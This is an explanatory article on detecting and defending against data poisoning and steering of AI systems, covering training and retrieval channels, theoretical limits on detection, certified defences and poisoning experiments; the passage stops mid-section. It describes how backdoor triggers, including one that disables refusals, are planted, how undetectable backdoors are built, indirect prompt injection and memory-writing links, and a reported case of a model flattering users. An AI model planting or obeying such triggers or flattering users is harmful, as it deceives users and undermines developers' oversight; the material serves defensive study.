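# Detecting and defending against deliberate data poisoning and steering of AI systems

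## What separates poisoning and steering from ordinary influence

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Much of what they say derives from material that strangers supplied, such as web pages, forum posts and ratings of earlier answers. Outsiders can therefore change the answers, and some try to do so deliberately to sell a product, spread a falsehood or plant a hidden behaviour. Far more people change the answers without thinking about it, by posting a review or clicking a thumbs-down button. Both groups use the same channels, so a company that wants to stop the first without silencing the second has to tell them apart.

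### The channels, and who can write to them

Developers build a model in stages, starting with pre-training. The developer gathers a vast amount of material. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* reports trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then has to predict the next word in sentences such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", an example from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. Its first guesses are more or less random. The training procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the guesses improve over millions of sentences. A planted page slightly shifts the same weights that every other page shifts, so the developer cannot look up its entry and delete it. Removing its influence exactly requires retraining the model,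 from scratch or from a saved earlier version, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2.

Almost anyone can publish material that may be used in pre-training. OpenAI states that public forum threads, blogs and posts may go into training after filters remove spam and other unwanted material. Some publishers release a training dataset as a list of web addresses, so someone with a little money can buy one of the listed domains and control what later users of the dataset download from it. Material that passes the filters can affect every user of the finished model, including the customers of other firms that build products on it.

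A pre-trained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of exemplary answers written by people or existing models. An outsider can add to this set only by getting a job as a trainer or producing a dataset that the developer chooses to adopt. Access is therefore more limited, but the effect again reaches everyone who uses the resulting model.

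The model is next trained on preference feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One common signal is the score from a second model, which is trained to predict which answers people choose when they compare them. OpenAI says feedback comes from AI trainers, employees, red teamers (testers who attack a model to find its flaws) and users whose settings permit it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, may train on a consumer's chats if the user has agreed to it or has sent feedback with the thumbs buttons. It doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, but Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* makes the same exception for feedback. Nearly anyone with an account can therefore submit ratings, and any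 change a rating makes to the model affects all its users.

Retrieval can influence an assistant's answers without changing its weights. While answering, the assistant fetches web pages or documents and places their text beside the user's question. Anyone can influence the answers by publishing a page that the assistant's search will find, and the page affects every user whose question brings it up. When an assistant searches a company's internal files instead, only people who can edit those files have this influence. A page can carry instructions as well as claims, because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection.

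An assistant's memory consists of the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. The user adds to it by talking to the assistant. An outsider can add to it too, if the assistant reads text that contains an instruction to remember something. Microsoft has found web links that work this way. The effect normally reaches only one user, but it can outlast the conversation in which it began.

### Definitions, and the difference between harm and intent

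Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. They describe attacks that distort a system's output as "deliberate interference" and exclude failures that arise without an adversary. Their definition therefore requires intent, so the taxonomy does not cover an honest user whose clicks make a model worse.

Some researchers reserve "poisoning" for tampering with training data, while others include tampering with the training procedure, where the victim receives a model that is already poisoned. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, say this causes confusion and call the latter "model poisoning". Chinese usage can be broader still. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) investigation into paid placement in AI answers, counts harmful,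 false or misleading material as poison whether it enters through training or retrieval. Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told the newspaper that he would rather not group all these cases together, and would first ask whether the problem arose during training or retrieval.

Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering data that a model will train on, in order to change its behaviour. Steering means deliberately pushing a system's answers in a chosen direction through any channel that outsiders can write to, whether or not anyone retrains the model. (Researchers also use "steering" for editing a model's internal activations, which is an unrelated technique.) Ordinary user influence is the effect of people who use, rate or write about things for their own purposes, with no plan to change the system for others. Most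 data poisoning is also steering, but an attacker who only wants to wreck a model poisons it without pushing its answers in a chosen direction. Steering can also be honest, as when a manufacturer puts accurate test reports online so that assistants will cite them.

An influence can do harm even if nobody meant it to. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and found that the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI reported no attacker. Among other changes, it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings in particular can favour agreeable answers. A small trial had looked good because the users in it liked the model.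 OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Paid attempts to sway a model can also have no effect. Wang Sheng, who runs the copyright department of the news site People's Daily Online, told 北京青年报 that a cheap promotional article may end up as noise even after an AI company's crawler has collected it. An operator who looks only for damage will notice the flattery but overlook the failed campaign.

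### What attackers are after

Some attackers want a system to work badly for everyone. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning. In one attack researchers designed against spam filters, the training examples labeled "spam" contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject real messages. This kind of attack is usually the easiest to detect because standard performance figures fall. Simple versions, such as mislabeling examples, may also require the attacker to control a large share of the training data.

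A targeted falsehood changes a model's answers on only one subject. For example, an attacker might want a model to misstate a single company's safety record. Overall performance hardly changes, so metrics that expose general degradation are of little help. Vassilev and colleagues consider targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Fendley and colleagues report that early attacks on language models used specific words or odd strings such as "cf". A trigger can also be subtler, such as a type of sentence structure. The attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and changes the answers that go with them, so the model learns to connect the two and otherwise performs as before. A trigger can serve as a password that switches off a model's refusals. Normally the attacker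 has to get data into training and later get the trigger into a prompt. But in some attacks nobody alters the prompt, and the model misbehaves whenever a user raises a certain subject, such as a political issue. Such a backdoor is hard to distinguish from a targeted falsehood.

The NIST taxonomy has no separate class for promotion. It only mentions, under indirect prompt injection, that attackers could make assistants recommend fraudulent products. Yet agencies openly sell promotion as generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that assistants will mention or recommend something. Wang Dingtao, an official of a Beijing industry association, described the routine to 北京青年报. The agency establishes which assistants and search terms matter to the client, then asks the assistants the same questions before and after placing articles. If the brand was missing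 before and now appears for the expected terms, the agency considers the job basically done. In a case that came to light in March 2026, a GEO system wrote and published articles about a smart wristband that did not exist, and some assistants then recommended it.

Promotion is also where deliberate and ordinary influence are most alike, because every firm with a website would like assistants to mention it. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who now works in legal public relations, proposes asking whether the information is false, which avoids the question of motive. An investigator can check whether a wristband exists but not what its promoter was thinking. However, this test catches honest mistakes and passes large numbers of accurate articles that one company paid for. It is also little help with a hidden command to recommend a brand, because a command is neither true nor false.

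### Five signals of deliberateness

An operator who does care about motive has to infer it. The most direct evidence is the content itself, such as a command addressed to an AI model or an example that looks unlike the rest of the dataset. Data sanitization, which means finding and removing suspect examples before training, relies on such differences, but skilled attackers try to erase them. In what Fendley and colleagues call a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has a label that a human checker would judge correct, so a reviewer who looks only for wrong labels finds nothing. Nor does a falsehood prove intent to deceive, since honest people post falsehoods every day.

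An account's history provides further evidence. A user who has praised every answer that mentions a certain brand, and rated nothing else, deserves a closer look. But a new account has no history, a patient attacker can build up a good one, and many web pages have no identifiable account behind them. Privacy protections also limit the evidence. Anthropic stores rated conversations for up to five years but detaches the feedback from the user's ID before using it, so whoever works with the ratings at that stage presumably cannot see what else the same person rated.

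Coordination between accounts is visible only when someone examines many of them together. Lian told 北京青年报 that a single article may pass for ordinary marketing, and only the batch reveals that all the articles support the same answer. The same is true of Sybil accounts, which one actor runs to look like many people. Innocent groups also leave this kind of pattern, such as fans, customers with the same broken appliance, and newspapers that reprint one agency story, while a lone attacker does not. Lian also warns of a "synthetic consensus", in which later models retrieve, cite and train on machine-written text until a single source looks like many. By then, many of those repeating the claim are not following any plan.

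Concealment is probably better evidence of intent, since hiding something takes effort. Vassilev and colleagues mention commands placed in the invisible parts of a page or written in Base64, an encoding most people can't read. People in the GEO trade have invented hospital doctors to vouch for products. But concealment is an imperfect sign, because an attacker may work in the open and a whistleblower has a decent reason to use a false name.

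Finally, an operator can check whether the person had the authority to make the change. A stranger has no authority to write to a user's memory through a web page, whatever the stranger intended. This test requires no guess about motives, which is a great advantage, but it can't distinguish an honest user who oversteps by accident from an intruder. It also doesn't help on channels where everyone has permission, since any user may click thumbs-down and any firm may publish a page. Nor does it catch a hired trainer who slips bad examples into the fine-tuning data, because the trainer is authorized to add examples.

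### Base rates

Vassilev and colleagues include banning users "if their intentions appear malicious" among the possible responses to attacks through prompts. How often users who appear malicious are actually innocent depends on the quality of the detector and on how many attackers there are.

Suppose 1,000,000 people give feedback and 1,000 of them are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

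| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, the share of attackers that the detector catches, is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. Precision, the share of flagged users who are attackers, is 950 out of 10,940, or about 9%. If the operator bans everyone on the list, it bans more than ten honest users for each attacker. Honest users outnumber attackers by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging 1% of them adds more people to the list than catching 95% of the attackers.

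Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because this detector is right about 99% of the million people, while one that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.9% of them. Precision also rises with the share of attackers in the population. If 100,000 of the million were malicious, the same detector would flag 95,000 attackers and 9,000 honest users, for a precision of 91%. On a test dataset in which half the users were attackers, its precision would be 99%. A high precision figure from the laboratory therefore means little without knowing how common attackers were in the test.

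With only 1,000 attackers, the operator would have to cut the rate of false flags from 1% to roughly 0.1% before half the flagged users were guilty. Running a second check on the flagged users can do better in theory. If it has the same error rates as the detector and its mistakes are independent of the detector's, about 900 attackers and 100 honest users remain on the list, for a precision of 90%, but another 50 or so attackers are missed. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a user with peculiar tastes may look odd both in what he writes and in his record.

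Calculating these figures requires knowing which 1,000 people are malicious. A researcher who planted them knows this, but the operator of a live assistant sees only 10,940 flagged accounts and has to check whether each one is malicious.

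## Theory on what can be detected and what can be guaranteed

A better detector would shorten the list of 10,940 flagged accounts, but there is a limit to how well any detector can do by examining only the data. Computer scientists have proved that malicious examples can be identical to honest ones, which makes them impossible to separate by inspection. They have also devised training methods that limit the damage without identifying the malicious examples. Most of these proofs concern classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories such as "spam" and "legitimate", rather than models that write text.

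### How large a malicious share a learner can tolerate

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li analysed a worst case that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had proposed in 1985. A learning algorithm receives labeled examples one at a time. Most are honest, but with some fixed probability an adversary supplies the example instead and can make it anything he likes. He has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the algorithm's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that an algorithm can reliably get its error rate below e only if the malicious share of the data is less than e/(1+e). For e = 1% this limit is about 0.99%, so a developer can't reliably get a classifier's error rate below 1% if one in every hundred training examples is malicious.

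The adversary succeeds by making the data look the same whichever of two possibilities is true. For example, a spam filter may have to classify two newsletters, A and B, where either A is legitimate and B is spam, or the reverse. The developer collects 10,100 messages labeled "legitimate", of which 100 (0.99%) come from the adversary.

| What is true | Other legitimate mail | Newsletter A | Newsletter B |
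|---|---|---|---|
| A is legitimate, B is spam | 9,900 honest | 100 honest | 100 planted |
| B is legitimate, A is spam | 9,900 honest | 100 planted | 100 honest |

Both rows contain the same messages. The adversary does the same to the messages labeled "spam", so each newsletter appears 100 times there as well. The algorithm receives identical data in either case and can only guess which case is true. If it labels A as spam when A is legitimate, it misclassifies 100 of every 10,000 honest legitimate messages, which is the 1% error that the developer wanted to stay below. With only 50 planted messages, the honest newsletter would outnumber the planted one by two to one, and the algorithm could use that difference to identify the true case.

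This limit holds for any algorithm, however much data and computing time it has, as long as the set of possible rules is varied enough to allow such a dilemma. It also applies to detection, because the planted copies of B in one row are the honest copies of B in the other. Only evidence from outside the dataset, such as who sent the messages or a few examples from a source the developer trusts, could distinguish the two cases.

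Kearns and Li also proved a partial converse. If the malicious share is below e/4, then with enough data, picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples achieves error e. A developer who wants 1% error can tolerate a malicious share of just under 0.25%, although finding that rule may take impractically long.

Random mistakes do much less harm. Kearns and Li cite earlier work by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird showing that an algorithm can still learn some kinds of rule when nearly half the labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random. Random errors cancel out as data accumulates, whereas an adversary places every error where it does harm. Ordinary users' mistakes cancel out only if they are random too. If users tend to reward flattery, their errors all push in the same direction, and more data does not help.

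More recent work has shifted the limit by a constant factor. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) considers classifiers that may answer with a probability instead of a single label. If the malicious share is η, a classifier that gives a single label can do no better than an error of about η/(1−η), which is Kearns and Li's formula rearranged. Blanc gives an algorithm that uses probabilities to achieve half that error. In the newsletter example, the filter would call each newsletter spam half the time, for an error of 0.5%. Blanc also considers a "nasty" adversary, who looks at the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt. A single-label classifier then has an error of up to twice the malicious share, and one that answers with probabilities can reduce this to one and a half times. It can reduce the error to the malicious share itself if the developer also has enough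 unlabeled data that nobody has tampered with.

These figures are averages over every input the classifier might receive. Someone who wants to corrupt the answers on one small subject needs far less malicious data. If one message in a million concerns the subject, the relevant e is one in a million, and the truth becomes unrecoverable when roughly one in a million training examples is malicious.

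### When a backdoor is just another feature

Planted examples that contradict nothing may be impossible to pick out. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without making assumptions about the data. A feature is any property that an input has or lacks, such as showing a cat's ears, so a trigger is a feature too. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Every label was still correct and the pictures looked at least somewhat realistic, but a classifier trained on them leaned towards "cat" whenever someone added a hat to a picture of something else. If ImageNet had happened to contain a lot of cats in hats, the classifier could have learned the same association without an attacker.

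They also found a backdoor that nobody had planted. Because of the way ImageNet's pictures of tennis balls look, adding a small tennis ball to another picture is enough to make a model trained on ImageNet answer "tennis ball". Someone who exploits this has the same power as an attacker who poisoned the data, but there are no poisoned examples to find.

Every method of detecting backdoors therefore relies on some assumption, and an attacker who identifies it can violate it. Many defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's internal representation of the data, but attackers have designed poison that doesn't. A defence that looks for small triggers will miss a large one, such as a hat. Another approach assumes that poisoned examples never help the model with clean inputs, so it fails against some clean-label attacks.

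Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on inputs with that feature changes when the training set gains one more example of it. One more picture of a rare dog breed makes a big difference to how well the model recognises the breed, while one more picture with grass in it makes hardly any. If g(k) is the average output on inputs with the feature when k training examples have it, the feature's strength at k is g(k+1) − g(k). A working backdoor trigger has to be strong at some k, because the model does not respond to it without poisoned examples and does respond with all of them, so g must rise somewhere in between. If an equally common natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's.

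This assumption makes it possible to prove that the poisoned examples can be found, provided that adding up the separate effects of the training examples predicts the model's output well. The poisoned examples are then the group whose members reinforce one another the most. Finding that group exactly would take far too long, so the researchers used an approximate search, which the proof does not cover. They estimated the effects by training 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labeled photographs, and then removed the 10% of examples that scored highest.

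This worked well in their tests. In one attack, which poisoned 1.5% of the training pictures, the removal raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 20% to 85%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. In another of the eight experiments, the assumption initially failed because the poison was so plentiful that one more example made no difference. The researchers had to re-estimate the effects with smaller random subsets.

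The method can't distinguish planted features from natural ones. An unpoisoned dataset also has a strongest feature, so the procedure would remove a tenth of that dataset too. Training 100,000 models is feasible only when the models are tiny.

### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about a more powerful attacker, one who trains the model. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier with a hidden backdoor, and anyone who has the secret key can get an application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

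The mechanism can use a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier behaves normally unless certain digits of the application form a valid signature. If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, it would have to forge a signature to find an input that reveals the backdoor. An inspector who can read the classifier's code might still notice the part that checks signatures.

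In the other construction, the firm trains the classifier with the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure starts from. Even if the bank examines every weight and every training example, no efficient test will distinguish the classifier from one trained without tampering.

These results hold only if the attacker controls the training, or at least its random numbers, the inspector has realistic computing power, and certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The construction that withstands inspection also works only for particular simple models, such as networks with a single hidden layer. Someone who plants web pages controls neither the training nor the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because existing statistical defences have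 been successful.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the theory to deeper networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They construct a backdoor that even an inspector with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of noticing. However, the network has to begin with a layer of random numbers that training does not change, and the backdoor has a narrower use, since it lets the trainer find very different inputs to which the network responds almost identically. Other researchers have designed undetectable backdoors for language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider these far from practical because they depend on very inefficient cryptographic tools.

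Defenders have better prospects against backdoors that come from poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) starts from the fact that the model has to learn such a backdoor. The attacker has a rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the training procedure must learn that rule from labeled examples. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training will fail too.

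Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when learning the rule was as hard as solving a cryptographic problem.

But the defender first needs a supply of triggered inputs, which usually come from red teams or from investigating an attack that has already happened. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. It also leaves out attackers who craft the training inputs instead of only choosing their labels. A developer who suspects nothing and has never seen the trigger is still in the position Khaddaj and colleagues describe.

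A defender could instead try to detect the trigger when it appears in a live input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) treats this as a game in which the attacker has to make a backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender can win efficiently if the model belongs to an efficiently learnable family of functions. If the family includes every computation of reasonable size, no efficient defence always works, assuming that a certain kind of code obfuscation is secure.

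### What a group can do with its share of the data

Users, as well as attackers, can coordinate to influence what a model learns from. In 2023 Moritz Hardt and colleagues developed a mathematical account of what they call algorithmic collective action, which *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes as coordinated behaviour by users who want to steer a model towards a shared goal. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) sets out a version in which a group makes up a share α of a platform's users. Its members all edit their data according to an agreed rule, and the platform trains on a mixture of edited and ordinary data. The aim is to determine how the group's success depends on α.

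Suppose the group's members put an unusual phrase into their product reviews and rate every product "excellent", hoping the model will predict "excellent" for any review that contains the phrase. Let ξ be the share of ordinary reviews that contain the phrase by coincidence. The group's reviews with the phrase then make up a share α of all reviews, and everyone else's make up a share (1−α)ξ. If the model predicts the most common rating for reviews with the phrase, it is certain to predict "excellent" once α > (1−α)ξ, which is equivalent to α > ξ/(1+ξ).

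This is Kearns and Li's formula with ξ in place of e. In both cases, the outcome depends only on who supplies more of the examples in a small disputed area. If 1,000 of a million ordinary reviews contain the phrase, a group that adds 1,001 reviews of its own determines what the model learns about the phrase. With a made-up word that nobody else uses, a single review would be enough in this idealised setting. Real models need more repetition than that, but the trigger's rarity may partly explain why about 250 planted documents could backdoor language models in an experiment by Anthropic and its partners.

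Often the signal is spread over many inputs, and the group outnumbers everyone else on some of them but not on others. If the model fits its data perfectly, the bound that Hardt and colleagues derived then guarantees the group a success rate of at least 1 − ξ(1−α)/α. If ξ is 0.1%, a group with 1% of the data will succeed at least 90% of the time, and a group with 0.2% at least about half the time. A group may do better than the bound, but it may also need a far larger share of the data if the outcome it wants is at odds with the rest of the data or if members can't choose their own labels. In calculations from *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), the group sizes of interest ran from 5% to 20% of the data for the label "Excellent" but from 55% to 99.5% for "Poor".

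None of these formulas includes motive. The share α could belong to delivery drivers protesting against an algorithm that sets their pay, fans who want their favourite singer recommended more often, artists who poison their own pictures to stop AI companies from training on them, or an advertising agency with 10,000 Sybil accounts. If two groups have the same share and signal, they have the same effect on the model. A defence that weakens any small coordinated group will therefore weaken a protest as much as an attack. An operator who wants to allow one and stop the other has to distinguish them using facts from outside the training data, such as the fact that no real people are behind the agency's accounts.

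Real groups are harder to organise than accounts run by a single actor, though this is a difference of degree. *Sync or Sink* (2025) studied what happens when members follow the agreed rule imperfectly. In some of its experiments, this reduced a group's success from 100% to just under 60%. A single actor who runs all the accounts with one script doesn't have this problem, so unusually precise coordination is some evidence of central control.

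### Certificates from majority votes

If the data may not reveal who is malicious, a developer can try to ensure that a limited number of malicious examples will not matter. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that sometimes even a backdoor that nobody can detect can be removed. This requires the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure. If they follow a straight line, for example, the developer can calculate the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to randomly chosen inputs, which are unlikely to trigger the backdoor. The answers to most questions people ask an AI system have no such structure.

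A more general approach is to train many classifiers on separate pieces of the data and have them vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses this approach to obtain certificates, which are proofs that a prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples are malicious. The developer first sorts the examples into, say, 1,000 groups using a hash function, a fixed formula that turns each example into a number. Because the formula uses only the example itself, adding a new example never moves an old one to a different group. The developer then trains one classifier on each group, using a procedure that always gives the same result for the same data. Each classifier votes on a new input, and the category with the most votes wins. Ties go to whichever category comes first in a fixed list.

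An inserted example lands in only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 600 classifiers vote "legitimate" and 400 vote "spam". Each changed vote reduces the lead of 200 by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. After 99 inserted examples, the count is at worst 501 to 499, and "legitimate" still wins. After 100, it may be 500 to 500, and the tie goes to whichever label comes first in the list. The prediction therefore tolerates 100 inserted examples if "legitimate" comes first and 99 if "spam" does.

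Deleting an example also affects only one group. Altering an example is the same as deleting the old version and inserting a new one, which may affect two groups, so this prediction tolerates 50 or 49 alterations.

The certificate holds no matter how cleverly the attacker designs the examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't have fooled the classifiers without poisoned data. But each certificate applies to a single prediction, and an input on which the classifiers vote 510 to 490 tolerates only 9 or 10 inserted examples. The certificate also shows only that the malicious examples didn't change the answer, not that the answer is right.

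In practice, the amount of poison the method can tolerate varies widely between datasets. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they could do so against only nine. The method is limited because each classifier trains on only a small part of the data. With 1,000 groups, a CIFAR-10 classifier would have 50 images to learn from, about five for each of the ten categories. Using fewer groups produces better classifiers but leaves fewer votes to spare.

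Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many useful features occur in only a few training examples. A classifier that must be unaffected by a handful of poisoned images will also learn nothing from a handful of clean images of something rare.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to classify an input accurately, a dataset of N examples can tolerate a number of malicious ones roughly proportional to N/n. For a task that takes 10,000 examples to learn, a dataset of one million could tolerate on the order of 100 malicious examples. If the conjecture is true, Levine and Feizi's method with the most data-efficient learner available is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

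A certificate's tolerance is also measured in examples rather than people. One person with 500 accounts can exceed a tolerance of 99 examples, so the operator still needs a separate limit on how much each person can contribute.

### Feedback that gives no reward for exaggeration

With preference feedback, honest users may also be tempted to misreport, because anyone with a strong opinion can gain influence by exaggerating it. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want. Suppose five people rate how formal an assistant should be from 0 to 10, and their true wishes are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If the developer takes the average, the result is 5, but the person who wants 8 can raise it to 5.4 by asking for 10. If the developer takes the median (the middle value), the result is 5 whether that person asks for 8 or 10. They could change it only by asking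 for less than 5, which would move the result further from what they want.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for training on feedback from several people are not strategyproof. Even one strategic rater out of k can leave the model substantially out of line with what the raters as a whole want. The paper also proves that any fully strategyproof method must perform k times worse than the best possible policy, so ten times worse with ten raters.

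The loss is large because the method has to ignore information that raters could exaggerate. If nine people slightly prefer short answers and a tenth badly needs long ones, long answers might be best overall. But if a method gives extra weight to people who claim a strong need, everyone will soon claim one.

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a compromise, the pessimistic median, which is only approximately strategyproof. Its results approach the best policy as the number of raters and the amount of data grow, provided that the data covers the relevant answers well enough. The penalty for strict strategyproofness, by contrast, grows with every rater.

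A median does not protect against ballot stuffing, however. If an attacker adds six Sybil accounts to the five people in the example, he controls a majority of the eleven votes and can put the median wherever he likes. A person who sincerely wants the assistant to praise a certain brand isn't misreporting, so a strategyproof method counts his vote like any other.

### Why these guarantees have not carried over to large language models

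Levine and Feizi's certificates depend on counting votes for a short list of possible answers. A chatbot writes free text, and 1,000 models might each word a correct answer differently. The models could instead vote on one word at a time. But each word depends on the ones before it, so the certificate would have to hold at every step, and a single close vote would leave the rest of the answer unprotected.

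The method would also be expensive, because the operator would need to run 1,000 models for every reply. Each would be trained on a thousandth of the data and would presumably be much less capable than one model trained on all of it. Fine-tuning 1,000 copies of one pre-trained model would be cheaper, but poison in the pre-training data could then influence every copy, so the certificate would cover only the fine-tuning data.

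In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list Levine and Feizi's method among the defences that researchers developed mainly for models with one kind of input. They write that when a model takes several kinds, such as pictures and text, defenders can no longer assume they know which one the attacker has compromised.

A recent proof about preference feedback illustrates how much theorists have to simplify. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who reverses some of the choices that raters made between pairs of answers. The developer then trains on the dataset with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits a model directly to such choices without first training a second model to predict them. Yang and colleagues study how many choices the attacker must reverse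 to make training produce a particular model.

They can answer this for log-linear models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing a given choice adds the same pull on the weights, whatever the weights currently are. The size of that pull is at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training procedure. Training settles on the attacker's chosen weights only if the reversed choices together cancel the original data's pull at those weights. If the original data's pull there has size G, the attacker has to reverse at least G/(2β) choices. With G = 20 and β = 0.1, this is 100, so a developer who could rule out 100 or more reversals would know that the attacker can't hit that target exactly.

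In a real language model, the features change during training, and the effect of reversing a choice depends on the current weights. Yang and colleagues give a formula for this case too, but the pulls are no longer fixed, so a developer can't add them up in advance. Their proof also requires training to have a single best solution, which neural networks generally lack. Kaneko's result applies to language models because it doesn't depend on the model's design, but only once somebody has collected examples of the trigger. Developers therefore need experiments to find out how much poisoned data a full-sized chatbot can withstand.

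## Experiments on how much poisoned data an attack needs

Researchers plant the poison themselves in these experiments, so they know exactly how much there is and can reduce it until the attack fails. They used to state the amount as a share of the training data. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues showed that someone who controls 0.1% of the pre-training data can plant several kinds of backdoor. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in a later experiment. If attackers always needed a fixed share, large models would be safer than small ones simply because developers train them on more text.

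### 250 documents in pre-training

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents in the training data or on their number. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that uses a fixed computing budget efficiently, so the largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times from different random starting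 points, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its prompt contained the trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continued with the trigger, and ended with 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. The researchers tested each model on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of its output. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

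With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, so a share about 20 times smaller was enough to poison the largest model.

The result fits the theory of collective action, since clean documents presumably never contained the trigger and more of them would not have provided examples that competed with the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

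They found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they started with a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with poisoned data. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made them less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

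The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. In these experiments, the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. Souly and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

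### Goals subtler than gibberish

Gibberish is convenient for researchers because they can measure it as soon as pre-training ends, but few attackers would want it. Anthropic's summary of the study limits the claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more data. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives post-training, the fine-tuning and other stages that turn the model into an assistant. Their Pythia experiments give some reason to doubt it, since further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

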